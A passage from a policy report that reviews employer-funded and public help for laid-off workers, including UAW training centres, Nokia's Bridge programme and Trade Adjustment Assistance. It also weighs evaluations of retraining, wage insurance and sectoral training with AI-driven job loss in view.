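The pledge was not binding, and there is no sign that anyone audited the training places. In *Measuring and Encouraging Employer-led Training Investments* (2019), the American Workforce Policy Advisory Board, a government advisory body, considered how to demonstrate delivery and suggested "company video storytelling" featuring employees who had benefited. Companies would naturally choose their happiest trainees, so the videos would be even less informative than a completion count.

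The board's other ideas were much better. It admitted to a "complete lack of data" on the size and effects of employers' training, warned that voluntary self-reporting could mislead, and asked federal statisticians to collect figures at least every two years, including on whether trained workers became more productive. Public data remain poor. Brookings' *How tech firms should address job concerns and skill development* (2026) says that federal agencies still lack information on how quickly firms adopt AI and how it affects hiring and firing, while companies keep their own data private. Brookings, a think tank, discloses that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are among its donors, though here it is asking for data that companies have been reluctant to share.

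### The carmakers' joint training centres

The big US carmakers put training money into their contracts with the United Auto Workers (UAW), which made these promises binding, unlike AT&T's and Amazon's. Ford and the union agreed to the first joint fund in 1982, after a downturn in which the company's workforce fell by almost half. The union accepted a wage freeze in return for profit sharing, some job protection and a training fund of five cents per hour worked, or about $100 a year for a full-time employee. With extra money from later contracts, Ford's national and local funds were due to reach $75 million in 1993 (Lofton and Pestillo, 1993, *Twelve Years of Workplace Cooperation*). Unlike the coal royalty, a charge on hours raises less money when the company replaces workers with machines.

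The money paid for current employees to study mathematics, technical skills or personal finance, and to get help planning their retirement. The partners also used it to open six regional centres, and later six more, which helped laid-off Ford workers retrain, relocate and find work. Lofton ran the union's Ford department and Pestillo was a Ford executive, so they were reviewing their own programme. They credit it with better quality and higher productivity, but give no figures for how many laid-off workers found jobs.

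At Chrysler, later Fiat Chrysler, executives made more than $3.5 million in illegal payments to union officials between 2009 and 2016, many of them through the equivalent training centre, according to the IRS's *FCA US LLC sentenced in connection with conspiracy to make illegal payments* (2021). Officials used the centre's credit cards to pay for designer shoes, golf and an Italian-made shotgun. Executives also paid off the $262,000 mortgage of General Holiefield, a UAW vice-president.

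Alphons Iacobelli, who led Fiat Chrysler's negotiations with the union, admitted that payments to union officials were meant to win concessions in bargaining, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fiat Chrysler's Former Vice President for Employee Relations Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy*. Prosecutors said the payments were meant to keep the officials "fat, dumb and happy", according to Bloomberg Law's *Fiat Chrysler Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy Over Union Bribes*. The company therefore harmed workers both by misusing their training money and by using it to weaken the people negotiating their pay.

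The company paid a $30 million fine and accepted an independent monitor for three years. By August 2021, courts had convicted 14 people, including three former company executives and two former UAW presidents, although the investigation also covered union officers' embezzlement unrelated to the company's payments. Iacobelli received the longest sentence, five and a half years.

Joint control is supposed to let each side catch the other's abuses, but this check fails when senior people on both sides benefit from them. Even the centre's lawful finances gave its overseers a stake in its spending. Tax-return data compiled by Civic Intelligence list Fiat Chrysler and the UAW as the centre's two highest-paid contractors, receiving about $8.3 million and $3.5 million respectively for management and training. That money may well have paid real instructors. Still, the musicians' trust was safer because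 an outside trustee held the money and paid each player directly.

All three carmakers have since replaced their centres. General Motors agreed in its 2019 contract to dissolve its centre, Automotive News reported, and FCA US (2021) did the same in its settlement with prosecutors. Trusts with what UAW-Ford calls "strict financial controls" now support Ford's joint programmes.

### Nokia's help for people it dismissed

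Nokia's Bridge programme is the strongest case for letting a company design its own help for laid-off workers. It grew out of a failure in 2008, when Nokia closed a profitable phone factory with about 2,300 workers in Bochum, Germany, and moved production to Romania, which led to large protests and calls for a boycott. Three years later, Nokia's phone business was collapsing and it planned to lay off 18,000 people in 13 countries, including those at the Romanian factory. A former personnel executive writes in the Times of San Diego (2025) that Nokia wanted to do better this time.

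Bridge ran from 2011 to 2014 and offered five routes: another job at Nokia, a job elsewhere, a new business, further study, or a plan of the worker's own. People starting a business could get up to €25,000 each, and as many as four could combine their grants, according to Kang, Rannikko and Tornikoski's *How a laid-off employee becomes an entrepreneur*. Some staff got six months' notice and kept their Nokia laptops and email addresses during that time, according to one of them in the BBC's *The upside to being let go by Nokia*. Nokia reportedly spent about €50 million on the programme, or €2,800 for each eligible worker, in addition to severance pay.

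Most of the published results come from Nokia or from people working closely with it.

| Result | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Knew their next step on the day they left | 60% | A business-school case built on the reflections of Nokia's leaders |
| Satisfied with the programme | 85% in Finland, 67% worldwide | Unclear, but probably Nokia |
| New firms | About 1,000 worldwide, 400 of them in Finland | Programme records and estimates |
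| New firms still active in May 2013 | 93% | A university survey designed with senior Nokia managers |
| Finnish leavers back in work by 2017 | Most | Official records linking employees to employers |

The 60% figure, from the Future Skills Centre's *Nokia's bridge program*, is impressive for a mass layoff. But if it applies to everyone eligible, about 7,200 people left without knowing what they would do next. Accounts differ on the number of new firms, mainly because some cover Finland and others the whole world. Fortune (2025) reports at least 400, not all of them start-ups in the usual sense, while Locke (2020), in *Corporates — back employee spinouts rather than just cutting jobs*, reports 300.

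The survival rate is probably too favourable. Kang and colleagues compare it with a Finnish norm of about 70% after two years, but many of Nokia's firms were less than two years old. Only about half the firms responded to the survey, and founders whose businesses had failed had less reason to reply.

The business grants also suited a particular kind of worker. Of the 150 or so founders in the survey, 91% had been to university, and only one had been an operator or supervisor in a factory or distribution centre. Two-fifths said they had long wanted to run their own business, and 12% said it was their only way out of unemployment. The founders valued the money more than the coaching. A similar offer might appeal to programmers who lose their jobs to AI, but probably to few claims clerks.

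Two studies published by the Finnish research institute Etla use official records instead of Nokia's own figures. *Structural change in the ICT sector* follows more than 20,000 people who left Nokia in Finland between 2009 and 2014 and finds that most got new jobs. *Ex-Nokians Eagerly Became Entrepreneurs and Business Angels* compares former Nokia staff with people who left other large Finnish technology companies and finds that the Nokia leavers were more than twice as likely to found a start-up.

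The study had a comparison group, which the other company programmes in this section lacked. However, it measures the difference between leaving Nokia and leaving another company, and Bridge was only part of that difference. Nokia may have attracted more enterprising people in the first place, and some people in the study left before Bridge began. A closer test would compare people who left Nokia just before the programme opened with similar people who left just after.

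Nokia had a commercial reason to be generous, because it needed the people it was dismissing to keep designing and making phones until their sites closed or shrank. A third of its phone sales in 2011 and 2012 came from new products developed and made at those sites. It completed the layoffs without a strike or other labour action in any of the 13 countries. An insurer that needs its claims clerks to check a new AI system's work for a year would have a similar reason to treat them well, but only until the system worked without them.

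The public also paid for some of the help. Nokia directed new entrepreneurs to national and regional business services. The European Commission offered €2.6 million for 821 people laid off by Nokia's separate networks business, according to PhoneArena's *EU wants to offer Finland €2.6M for laid-off Nokia workers*. That is about €3,200 a person, slightly more than Nokia spent on each worker eligible for Bridge.

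Microsoft bought Nokia's phone business in 2014 and soon began dismissing its staff too. It set up a similar Finnish programme called Polku, and by autumn 2017 more than 80% of participants had found a job, according to Arbora Global. Again, there was no comparison group. Since January 2017 Finnish law has required employers to provide job coaching for people they lay off. A Microsoft shop steward said the law made no difference at the company because it already provided coaching, but workers at less generous firms now have a right to some of the same help.

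## What did Trade Adjustment Assistance achieve, and who paid for it?

Finland made employers help the people they dismissed. From 1962, the United States instead used taxpayers' money to help workers who lost their jobs to imports, through a federal programme called Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). At its most generous, TAA paid for more than two years of training and income support. Economists have measured its results against comparison groups, which companies have rarely done for their own programmes. But TAA never reached most of the workers it was meant for, and it closed to newly displaced workers in 2022.

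### The bargain of 1962

Lower tariffs make many goods cheaper but put some people out of work. In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor argued that a government could tax the people who gained from lower tariffs and compensate those who lost, leaving nobody worse off. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) traces the first major American proposal for such compensation to David McDonald, head of the steelworkers' union. McDonald put it to a presidential commission in 1954, which rejected it 16 to 1.

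President Kennedy took up the idea of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) because he wanted to cut tariffs and needed the unions' support. *Costs and Benefits of Trade Adjustment Assistance* (Aho and Bayard, 1984) describes TAA as part of the package that secured that support. Kennedy told Congress that people hurt by foreign competition "should not be required to bear the full brunt of the impact".

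Taxpayers funded TAA through federal appropriations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers*. Kaldor wanted the winners to pay, but companies that imported goods or moved their factories abroad paid no special charge. In 1974 Congress created a trust fund that was supposed to grow with imports, but the government never put it into effect.

Some companies even benefited. The 1962 law offered loans, tax breaks and technical advice to firms struggling against imports. Free help for dismissed workers could also make layoffs easier, and Hyman (2018) points out in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* that a factory might lay off more workers if it knew they qualified for TAA.

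### From petition to payment

Congress changed the rules often. Under the 2002 version, which covered the workers in the largest evaluation, a claim went through these steps.

1. **Petition.** A group of three or more workers, their employer, their union or a state career centre asked the Labor Department to investigate a layoff, within a year of its date.
2. **Certification.** An investigator in Washington could demand the firm's confidential records, and usually decided within 60 days. The firm qualified if imports had cut its sales, if it had moved production abroad, or if it was a supplier or customer of an affected firm. Approval covered everyone the plant laid off over a period of about three years, whoever had filed the petition.
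3. **Training.** TAA paid for up to two years of job training, plus remedial courses for people who needed them. Workers chose their own course with advice from a state career centre.
4. **Income support.** Unemployment benefit usually ran out after 26 weeks. TAA then paid the same weekly amount for another 26 weeks to workers who were training, had finished training or had a waiver. Those still in training could get 52 more weeks, and remedial students a further 26.
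5. **Health insurance.** A tax credit covered 65% of the cost of a policy for the worker and family.
6. **Wage insurance.** Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could instead receive up to half of the pay gap for two years, to a maximum of $10,000.

Between 2001 and 2016, the typical recipient got about $7,500 a year for training and $15,000 a year in income support, by Hyman's figures.

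### How many people did it reach?

The number of people who got help varied widely. The government approved no petitions until November 1969, then certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981, nearly 700,000 of them in 1980. In the late 1990s, TAA and a related programme for workers affected by the North American trade agreement together cost about $260 million a year. In fiscal year 2010, after a recession and an expansion of the rules, Congress provided nearly $1 billion and the Labor Department certified about 280,000 workers.

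TAA fell furthest short when imports from China surged in the 2000s. Leibenluft cites an estimate by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson that the surge eliminated as many as 2 million jobs. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered only about 130,000 workers a year, counting those affected by imports from any country, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. At 130,000 a year, covering 2 million people would have taken about 15 years.

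Many workers who qualified never used the programme. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) found that only about half of eligible workers received a significant service, from under 30% in some states to over 80% in others. The long-run totals are consistent with this. Petitions filed from 1974 to 2016 covered about 8.2 million workers, of whom the department approved about 5.2 million (63%), and it says that TAA has helped more than 2.5 million.

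Low take-up is partly harmless, because some people found work before they needed help. The more serious problem is that other workers missed out on help because their petitions failed or they never filed one.

### Did the training raise earnings?

The two most informative studies of TAA's training reached opposite conclusions. Schochet and colleagues, mostly at the research firm Mathematica, carried out the first for the Labor Department. They matched TAA participants from 26 states, most of whom had lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006, with people from the same areas who had claimed unemployment benefit after losing manufacturing jobs but did not qualify for TAA. They could not assign people to TAA at random because everyone who qualified had a right to it. They matched people on age, education, health, previous pay, length of service and many other characteristics.

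| Year after job loss | Participants' average earnings | Comparison group's average earnings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $3,053 | $15,728 | –$12,700 |
| Second | $9,574 | $22,561 | –$13,000 |
| Third | $13,548 | $20,999 | –$7,500 |
| Fourth | $15,917 | $19,189 | –$3,300 |

Participants spent an average of 49 weeks in education and training, against 6 weeks for the comparison group, which helps explain why they earned less at first. They were still earning less in the fourth year, when only 37% of those who had trained for an occupation and were working had jobs in that occupation. Over the first three years, participants received nearly $11,000 more in benefits, which replaced only about a third of the earnings they had given up. After adding the government's costs, the evaluators put the net loss to society at $53,802 per participant.

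Hyman used a different method, based on how the Labor Department assigned petitions to investigators. Assignments depended mainly on how busy each investigator was, and some investigators approved far more petitions than others. Two similar factories could therefore get different decisions depending on who was free.

For example, suppose lenient investigators approve 80% of petitions and strict ones approve 50%. Ten years later, workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators have earned $15,000 more on average. The choice of investigator affected approval for only 30% of workers, so TAA must have raised those workers' earnings by an average of $15,000 ÷ 0.3, or $50,000.

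Those inputs are invented, but $50,000 is roughly what Hyman found using Census Bureau earnings records for about 300,000 workers. Approved workers gave up around $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but after ten years they were about $50,000 ahead in total. A third of the gain came from higher pay and the rest from working more.

But the annual gain had disappeared by the tenth year. It faded only in states where training was short, and Hyman suspects that brief courses taught skills that were soon no longer in demand. After counting the cost of training, benefits and lost earnings, Hyman estimates an annual return on the money of between zero and 9.1%.

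### Why the two studies disagree

One reason is that the Mathematica study stopped after four years, when participants were still catching up, while Hyman followed workers for ten. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Mathematica's participants had already lost about $37,000 by then, far more than the $10,000 in Hyman's study.

The recession of 2007–09 also distorted the earlier study. Participants were in training while the comparison group found jobs, and then had to look for work when few firms were hiring. Among people who claimed unemployment benefit in 2006 or later, both groups faced the recession, and participants earned as much as the comparison group in the fourth year.

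The most important difference is probably who enrolled. Someone who finds a good job within a month doesn't need a two-year course, so TAA may have attracted people who were already struggling. Matching on age and past pay cannot fully correct for this. When Schochet and colleagues compared only people who had used up their unemployment benefit, participants were more likely than non-participants to be working by the end of the fourth year and earned about the same. The researchers regard this as the most favourable plausible estimate, since the offer of training may itself have led people to use up their benefit.

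Hyman's method avoids this problem because workers could not choose their investigator, which makes his result more convincing, although it describes mainly workers from stand-alone factories, many of them rural. It also averages over everyone approved, including people who never enrolled, so both the early losses and the later gains look smaller. TAA's training probably raised earnings, but slowly and not permanently.

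Hyman's $50,000 figure also applies specifically to workers whose petitions a lenient investigator would approve and a strict one would reject. In these cases, it was hard to say whether imports were to blame. The workers gained from the programme anyway, so strict investigators were turning away people it could have helped.

### The evidence for wage insurance

TAA's wage insurance produced faster results than its training. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compares people who lost their jobs just after turning 50, the minimum age for the insurance, with people who lost them just before. The two groups should be almost identical except that only the older one qualified. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which leads some people to stop working, so the researchers measured that effect among workers whose TAA petitions had failed and removed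 it from their estimate.

The study covered 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms. Eligibility for wage insurance made people 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but this effect disappeared after four years. Over those four years, eligible workers earned more than $18,000 more, excluding the insurance payments, than workers just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630 on average. This was mainly because eligible workers returned to work about three months sooner. Some supporters had hoped wage insurance would help workers switch industries, but eligible workers were no more likely to do so. There was also no sign that they settled for lower wages.

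The researchers calculate that wage insurance more than paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefit. If that holds for AI, the money need not come from companies. But a programme for millions of people might do less well, because participants would compete for the same jobs. The study also covers only people around 50. The younger workers in the comparison could still get TAA's training and longer benefits, which probably kept some of them out of work for a while. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, suggests that wage insurance and TAA training may have similar effects in the long run.

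A Canadian trial covered 75% of the pay gap, more than TAA did, but had only modest effects. It required people to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and many couldn't. More than 40% of the eligible Americans who found work took longer. RAISE US's wage insurance pilots could easily fail for the same reason if they set a short deadline.

### "Burial insurance" and the need for renewal

By the 1970s, American unions were calling TAA "burial insurance" because it paid workers after they lost their jobs and did nothing to save those jobs. Leibenluft agrees that politicians used the programme as an excuse to avoid trade policies that might have prevented some of the job losses.

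Some evidence suggests that TAA also reduced opposition to trade. In a study of the 2004 election that Leibenluft describes, the political scientist Yotam Margalit found that job losses from foreign competition reduced the governing party's vote more in places where the government had refused more of the workers who applied for help. Another study found that counties with more successful TAA petitions asked for tariff protection less often. Supporters of free trade would see that as a success, but a steelworker trying to keep a mill open would see it as proof of the unions' complaint. The complaint is fair when it comes to preventing job losses, but $50,000 is a substantial sum for people who had mostly earned less than that in a year.

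TAA's link to trade deals also made it vulnerable. Congress usually renewed or expanded it alongside laws that lowered tariffs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Firms* notes. When support for trade deals fell in both parties, TAA lost the bills that had usually included its renewal. Its rules reverted to a narrower version in July 2021, and a year later the Labor Department could no longer certify new workers.

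Workers certified before the deadline kept their benefits, which Congress was still funding according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). By March 2025, 1,147 petitions covering another 192,296 workers were waiting for an investigation that the law did not allow, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025). That is more workers than employers cut in the first eleven months of 2026 for reasons they attributed to AI. The department shut its online petition system in May 2025, but it still instructs people on its website to send petitions by fax or email. The Trump administration has proposed ending what remains of the programme.

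A similar programme for AI would be harder to get through Congress. Kennedy needed the unions' support to cut tariffs, so the unions could demand something in return. AI developers do not need a vote in Congress to release a new model, so workers have no equivalent chance to bargain.

### Could anyone prove that AI took a job?

The need to prove what caused a job loss would be TAA's worst weakness if it were applied to AI. This was already a problem with imports, where small changes in the legal test, and in how strictly officials applied it, determined whether workers got any help.

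| Period | What petitioners had to show | Petitions approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 to late 1969 | That imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of the job loss | None of 26 |
| Late 1970s | That imports "contributed importantly" | 65% |
| 1980 | The same | 81% |
| 1981–82 | Congress voted for a stricter test, that imports mattered at least as much as any other cause | Under 15% |

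The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the stricter test as a response to the programme's rapid growth. The Reagan administration also treated claims more strictly. Imports are unlikely to have suddenly become so much less harmful.

Investigators of import-related job losses had customs records and sales figures, and they still disagreed often enough to make Hyman's study possible. Investigators of AI-related losses would have less evidence, since an insurer's software bill does not show whether the system replaced any clerks. Clerks at an insurer that uses no AI could also lose their jobs because a rival automated, cut its prices and took the customers. To prove that, they would need evidence from inside the rival company.

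Employers' cooperation would also be harder to get. Companies filed 36% of TAA petitions, and Hyman finds that these were about 22 percentage points more likely to succeed than petitions from state career centres. Employers had little to lose by blaming foreign competition, but blaming their own software is more awkward. That may be why no layoff notice in New York cited AI in the first year of the state's disclosure rule. If the law also billed employers for each worker they replaced with AI, they would have a strong reason to deny it. Taxpayer funding meant that importers didn't have to pay, but it also made it easier for employers to be honest about why they were cutting jobs. A charge on all firms, whether or not they had displaced anyone, would preserve that advantage.

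Slow proof means slow help. Even under TAA, 27% of participants had claimed unemployment benefit more than 90 days before they became eligible.

The Century Foundation, another think tank, has proposed a partial solution in which the Labor Department would keep a list of occupations affected by automation and use it, together with information about a particular layoff, to decide who qualifies. Leibenluft suggests going further and making people in high-risk occupations or industries automatically eligible when they lose their jobs.

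An automatic rule would help some people who lost their jobs for other reasons. Suppose an insurer dismisses 200 clerks and AI is responsible for half of the cuts. At $10,000 a person, helping all 200 costs $2 million instead of $1 million. But the extra money is not wasted if the other 100 also need help, and Hyman's findings suggest that people with doubtful claims can benefit. A list of eligible jobs could also go out of date within months as AI improves, and it would still miss graduates who had never held one of those jobs.

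The simplest answer is to help workers regardless of why they lost their jobs. Unemployment insurance already does this, covering a dismissed claims clerk whether the job went to an AI system, went to a foreign call centre or was cut. In 1973 President Nixon proposed replacing TAA with better unemployment benefits for everyone. Leibenluft would also make most help universal, with extra support for people who face unusual difficulties because of AI. One argument for this is that it would be unfair to give a well-paid programmer displaced by AI much more than a low-paid worker laid off for another reason. In October 2026 four Democratic senators introduced the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act*, which would guarantee at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefit in every state and create "transition wages" for people who retrain.

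## Which kinds of help raise displaced workers' earnings?

AI companies mostly offer training, so their credibility depends partly on whether training works. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic describe the evidence on retraining as mixed. Jacobs's *AI & the Retraining Challenge* is more critical, finding little sign that American public programmes have helped. Jacobs researches AI policy at Google DeepMind, but the essay is not an official company document. It relies partly on a four-year evaluation of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), whose trainees were still catching up when the evaluation ended. Other studies are more encouraging, but results depend heavily on the kind of training, who receives it and whether employers are hiring when the training ends.

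### Counselling beat training in the national experiment

The largest American trial covered the job centres run under the Workforce Investment Act, the main federal job-training law from 1998 to 2014. Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* reports what happened after a lottery divided more than 34,000 job seekers at over 200 centres into three groups. The first group could use only basic services, such as job listings and computers. The second could also get counselling and skills assessments, and the third could use all of these services and apply for training money. These limits lasted 15 months. The centres were in 28 areas that Mathematica chose at random so that the results would represent the whole country.

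Counselling raised earnings. In a survey, the counselling group reported earning about $7,100 (20%) more than the comparison group over 30 months. Official records show a smaller gain of $3,300 (7%) over three years. The official figure is probably more reliable because it covers everyone and doesn't depend on memory, although it misses self-employment. Even using that figure, the net benefit to society was about $3,000 per person.

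The $3,300 difference is surprisingly large, given that the second group averaged only 27 more minutes of one-to-one assistance than the first. The extra time is unlikely to explain it by itself, but counsellors may have steered people towards better choices. The second group was more likely to earn a credential, even though its members had to find other funding for courses.

Adding training money produced no gain in earnings over the 30 months. Mathematica calls this result inconclusive because so many people in the second group trained anyway, at their own expense or with other funding. Half of the third group enrolled in a course, compared with 41% of the second, so the added money led only about one more person in eleven to enroll.

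Some of the courses also seem to have been a poor fit. About one in five trainees in the third group left a course before finishing it. Of those who trained for a particular occupation, only 41% found a job in it, a similar share to that in TAA. Unemployment was also around 8% at the time, and training budgets were at their lowest for more than a decade. Because 77% of the people in the trial had no qualification beyond high school, the results may not apply to a laid-off programmer or accountant.

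### Training takes time to pay off

*What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) combined 207 evaluations of programmes for unemployed people in dozens of countries. Germany and Denmark contributed the most estimates. The table shows the average effect on participants' chances of having a job, in percentage points.

| Type of help | Within a year of finishing | One to two years after | More than two years after |
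|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Help with job search | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Subsidised job in a private firm | 1.1 | 6.2 | 21.1 |
| Subsidised public job | 3.6 | –1.1 | 0.8 |

Training takes time to raise employment because people on a course usually stop looking for work. A later gain of 6 or 7 percentage points is substantial. For comparison, the employment gap between American men who stopped at high school and those with a two-year degree is about 10 points. The 21-point figure for subsidised private jobs is much less reliable because it comes from only 16 estimates, and studies that followed the same programme over time show no such growth.

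Only 13% of the training estimates come from randomised trials. Across all types of help, the effects in randomised trials shrink from 4.4 points in the first year to 0.5 after two years, while those in other studies grow from 0.9 to 11. Card and colleagues caution against giving this contrast much weight, because the randomised trials more often tested help with job search. When they adjust for such differences, the two kinds of study give similar results on average. Still, the long-run case for training depends mainly on studies in which participants or officials chose who received training, rather than studies that assigned it at random.

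Training also produced larger gains for women and for people who had been out of work for a long time. The gains were about 6 points smaller in programmes limited to people aged 25 or over than in mixed-age programmes. A clerk who has looked for work for a year is therefore a better candidate for a course than one who lost a job last week and may soon find another. The review left out financial incentives such as earnings subsidies, so it does not compare training with wage insurance, which got older TAA workers back into jobs about three months sooner.

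### Training for people leaving AI-exposed jobs

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), examined federally funded training between 2012 and 2023. Of more than 1.6 million periods of training, they could use only 108,215, because many records lacked an occupation. They counted a job as exposed if its tasks suited machine learning better than those of the median occupation. Common examples were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk. They matched each trainee with a similar person from the same broad occupation who had received only job-search help in the same year.

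In the nine months after their courses, trainees from exposed jobs earned about $1,470 more per quarter than the workers they were matched with, a gain of around 14%. Trainees from less exposed jobs gained somewhat more. People who aimed for another exposed occupation, such as a cashier training for office work, gained about $1,040 per quarter, 29% less than exposed workers as a whole.

This result suggests that displaced workers should be wary of moving from one exposed occupation to another. Hyman and colleagues interpret it as a penalty for deepening AI-specific skills, but their data can't establish that. They recorded the job each person was aiming for, not whether the course taught anyone to use AI, and a job counts as exposed because machines could do much of it. Most of the courses also predate ChatGPT.

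The overall gain may be overstated. Caseworkers decide who can train, and they have good reason to favour people likely to finish the course and find work. The researchers treat these decisions as a source of near-random variation and show that the two groups had similar earnings beforehand, but earnings records don't measure motivation. The main sample also includes only people who had found work again, although including the others barely changes the estimate. Nine months is too short to tell whether the gain lasts.

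The national experiment found no gain from training under much the same federal programmes, but this does not necessarily contradict the study. The experiment's second and third groups differed in enrolment by only 9 percentage points, so if training adds $1,470 a quarter, their average earnings would have differed by about $130 a quarter. A gap that small is easy to miss among people whose earnings vary by thousands of dollars.

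Studies disagree about whether programmes help more when the economy is weak or strong. Hyman and colleagues find that most of the gains came in recent years, when employers were short of workers. Card and colleagues find that programmes do better when the economy is weak. They also find that the best results come when people enrol during a slump and finish during a recovery. This may reconcile the two findings, since people then train while few firms are hiring and look for work when many are. If AI permanently reduces the demand for clerks, no recovery will bring those jobs back, so the choice of occupation matters more than the timing of a course.

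### Sectoral training has the best results

Sectoral training prepares people for specific jobs in one industry. Organisers design the courses with employers who are hiring, and usually screen applicants and help graduates find jobs. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed randomised trials of such programmes for low-wage workers and found earnings gains of 12% to 34% after training.

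Year Up has some of the strongest evidence that it raises earnings. It takes people aged 18 to 24 who have finished high school, trains them full-time for six months and then places them as interns at large firms for another six, according to Abt Global, which evaluated it. Most prepare for work in information technology or financial services. *Benefits That Last* (Fein and Dastrup, 2022) found that after seven years participants were earning $1,895 a quarter more than the comparison group, a gain of 28%.

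*Still Bridging the Opportunity Divide for Low-Income Youth*, a report from the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF), puts the net cost of this help at $23,135 per participant. The earnings gain of $1,895 a quarter takes about three years to cover that. Fein and Dastrup estimate that society got back $2.46 over seven years for each dollar spent. RAISE US could fund about 21,600 such places with its first $500 million.

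WorkAdvance cost less, at roughly $5,000 to $7,000 a person, but its results were less consistent. *Costs, Benefits, and Five-Year Impacts from the Workadvance Evaluation* (Schaberg and Greenberg, 2019) describes how four providers in New York City, Tulsa and northeast Ohio tried the same model, with a lottery deciding which of 2,564 people could join. MDRC, which evaluated WorkAdvance, reports that Per Scholas, a Bronx provider that trains people for technology jobs, raised earnings by 14% in the seventh year. The other three providers had no statistically significant effect on earnings by then, according to a review by the U.S. Department of Labor.

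Project QUEST in San Antonio, which mainly prepares people for health-care jobs, also produced lasting gains in a smaller randomised trial.

Most of the programmes' benefit comes from better-paid jobs rather than from more people working. Katz and colleagues argue that the programmes help by teaching skills that many employers recognise and by getting people into industries that would otherwise overlook them. Employers have a reason to provide too little of this training. If an insurer pays $6,000 to teach a clerk network support, a rival can hire the clerk the next day for slightly more money. A foundation or an AI developer isn't counting on the clerk to stay, which is a good argument for outside funding from any source.

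### Why sectoral programmes stay small

Screening is one obstacle to expanding these programmes. Applicants are screened before the lottery, so screening doesn't bias the trials, but the results cover only people who passed. A programme that needed to fill ten times as many places would have to admit people it now turns away, and they might gain less.

These programmes also serve people who start from low pay. One of MDRC's two main measures of success in WorkAdvance was whether a participant earned at least $40,000 in the seventh year. The displaced worker in the earlier example would count as a success by that measure, despite a drop in pay from $60,000 to $45,000. Nobody has shown that a sectoral course can restore a professional's previous salary.

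Copying a programme is also harder than funding it, as the three weaker WorkAdvance sites suggest. For *AI and the Future of Workforce Training*, Oschinski, Crawford and Wu (2024) discussed with researchers and training providers what prevents good programmes from growing. The obstacles included fragmented systems, too little public money and uneven participation by employers. Per Scholas needs technology firms in New York to tell it what they want and then hire its graduates. A college in a town with one large employer can't reproduce those relationships by using the same syllabus.

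By Jacobs's figures, about 200,000 people a year receive federal training vouchers, at a total cost of about $500 million, or $2,500 each. Year Up's net cost per person is about nine times that, and spending as much on every voucher recipient would cost $4.6 billion a year. Recipients must choose among some 75,000 courses with little information for comparing their results. About 40% of trainees prepare for low-wage support roles, including nursing assistant, which pays less than $25,000 a year.

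AI may also make Year Up's results harder to repeat. Year Up recruited the people in its trial about a decade ago and sent them into entry-level jobs in technology and finance, fields where young people now seem to be having trouble getting hired. The trial shows that Year Up was very good at getting people into such jobs, but its success depended on firms wanting junior staff.

### Certificates and job-matching tools

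Online certificates cost far less, so they appeal to companies that want to reach millions of people. Susan Athey and Emil Palikot's *The Value of Non-Traditional Credentials in the Labor Market* (2024) describes their trial on the online course platform Coursera with more than 800,000 people, mostly in developing countries and without degrees, who had just finished a technology or business course. A randomly chosen group was encouraged to display their certificates on LinkedIn and given an easier way to do so. A year later, they were 6% more likely than the others to report a new job.

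That is a good result for a reminder, but the effect is 6% of the usual rate of finding a new job, not 6 percentage points. Everyone in the trial had already completed a course, so it measures the value of showing employers a certificate, not whether the course taught anything useful.

Software that recommends vacancies raises employment, but only slightly. In *How Can AI Improve Search and Matching?* (2023), Thomas Le Barbanchon, Lena Hensvik and Roland Rathelot tested an AI recommender on Sweden's largest online job board. Job seekers who received its suggestions had 0.6% higher employment over the following six months, or six more people in work for every 1,000 who would have found it anyway. The tool may still be worthwhile, since each extra suggestion costs almost nothing. But the result suggests that a service like Arkansas's LAUNCH, which RAISE US supports, may also have only a small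 effect.

No randomised trial of a course in AI skills appears to have published earnings results yet, so there is no direct evidence that OpenAI's plan to certify 10 million Americans will raise their earnings. Completion counts won't provide that evidence, but OpenAI could get it by offering places on a popular course by lottery and comparing applicants' later earnings.

### Training cannot create the vacancy

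Training can help one person get a job at another's expense, as in the AT&T example, and even a perfect trial may not reveal this. Suppose 1,000 dismissed clerks compete for 600 vacancies, and a lottery gives 300 of the clerks a course that employers like.

| | Jobs if nobody trains | Jobs if the 300 train |
|---|---|---|
| The 300 who win places | 180 | 240 |
| The other 700 | 420 | 360 |
| Total | 600 | 600 |

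The course moved 60 jobs from untrained clerks to trained ones, leaving the total number of clerks in work unchanged. A researcher comparing the two groups would find 80% of the trained clerks in work, against 51% of the others, and report a gain of 29 percentage points.

Card and colleagues point out that the studies in their review generally ignore effects on non-participants. They name one exception, a French experiment by Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues, *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (2013). It varied the share of young, educated job seekers who were offered intensive job-search help across 235 local areas, from none to all. People who got the help found stable jobs faster, but the gains soon faded and came partly at the expense of job seekers who didn't get it, especially where jobs were scarce.

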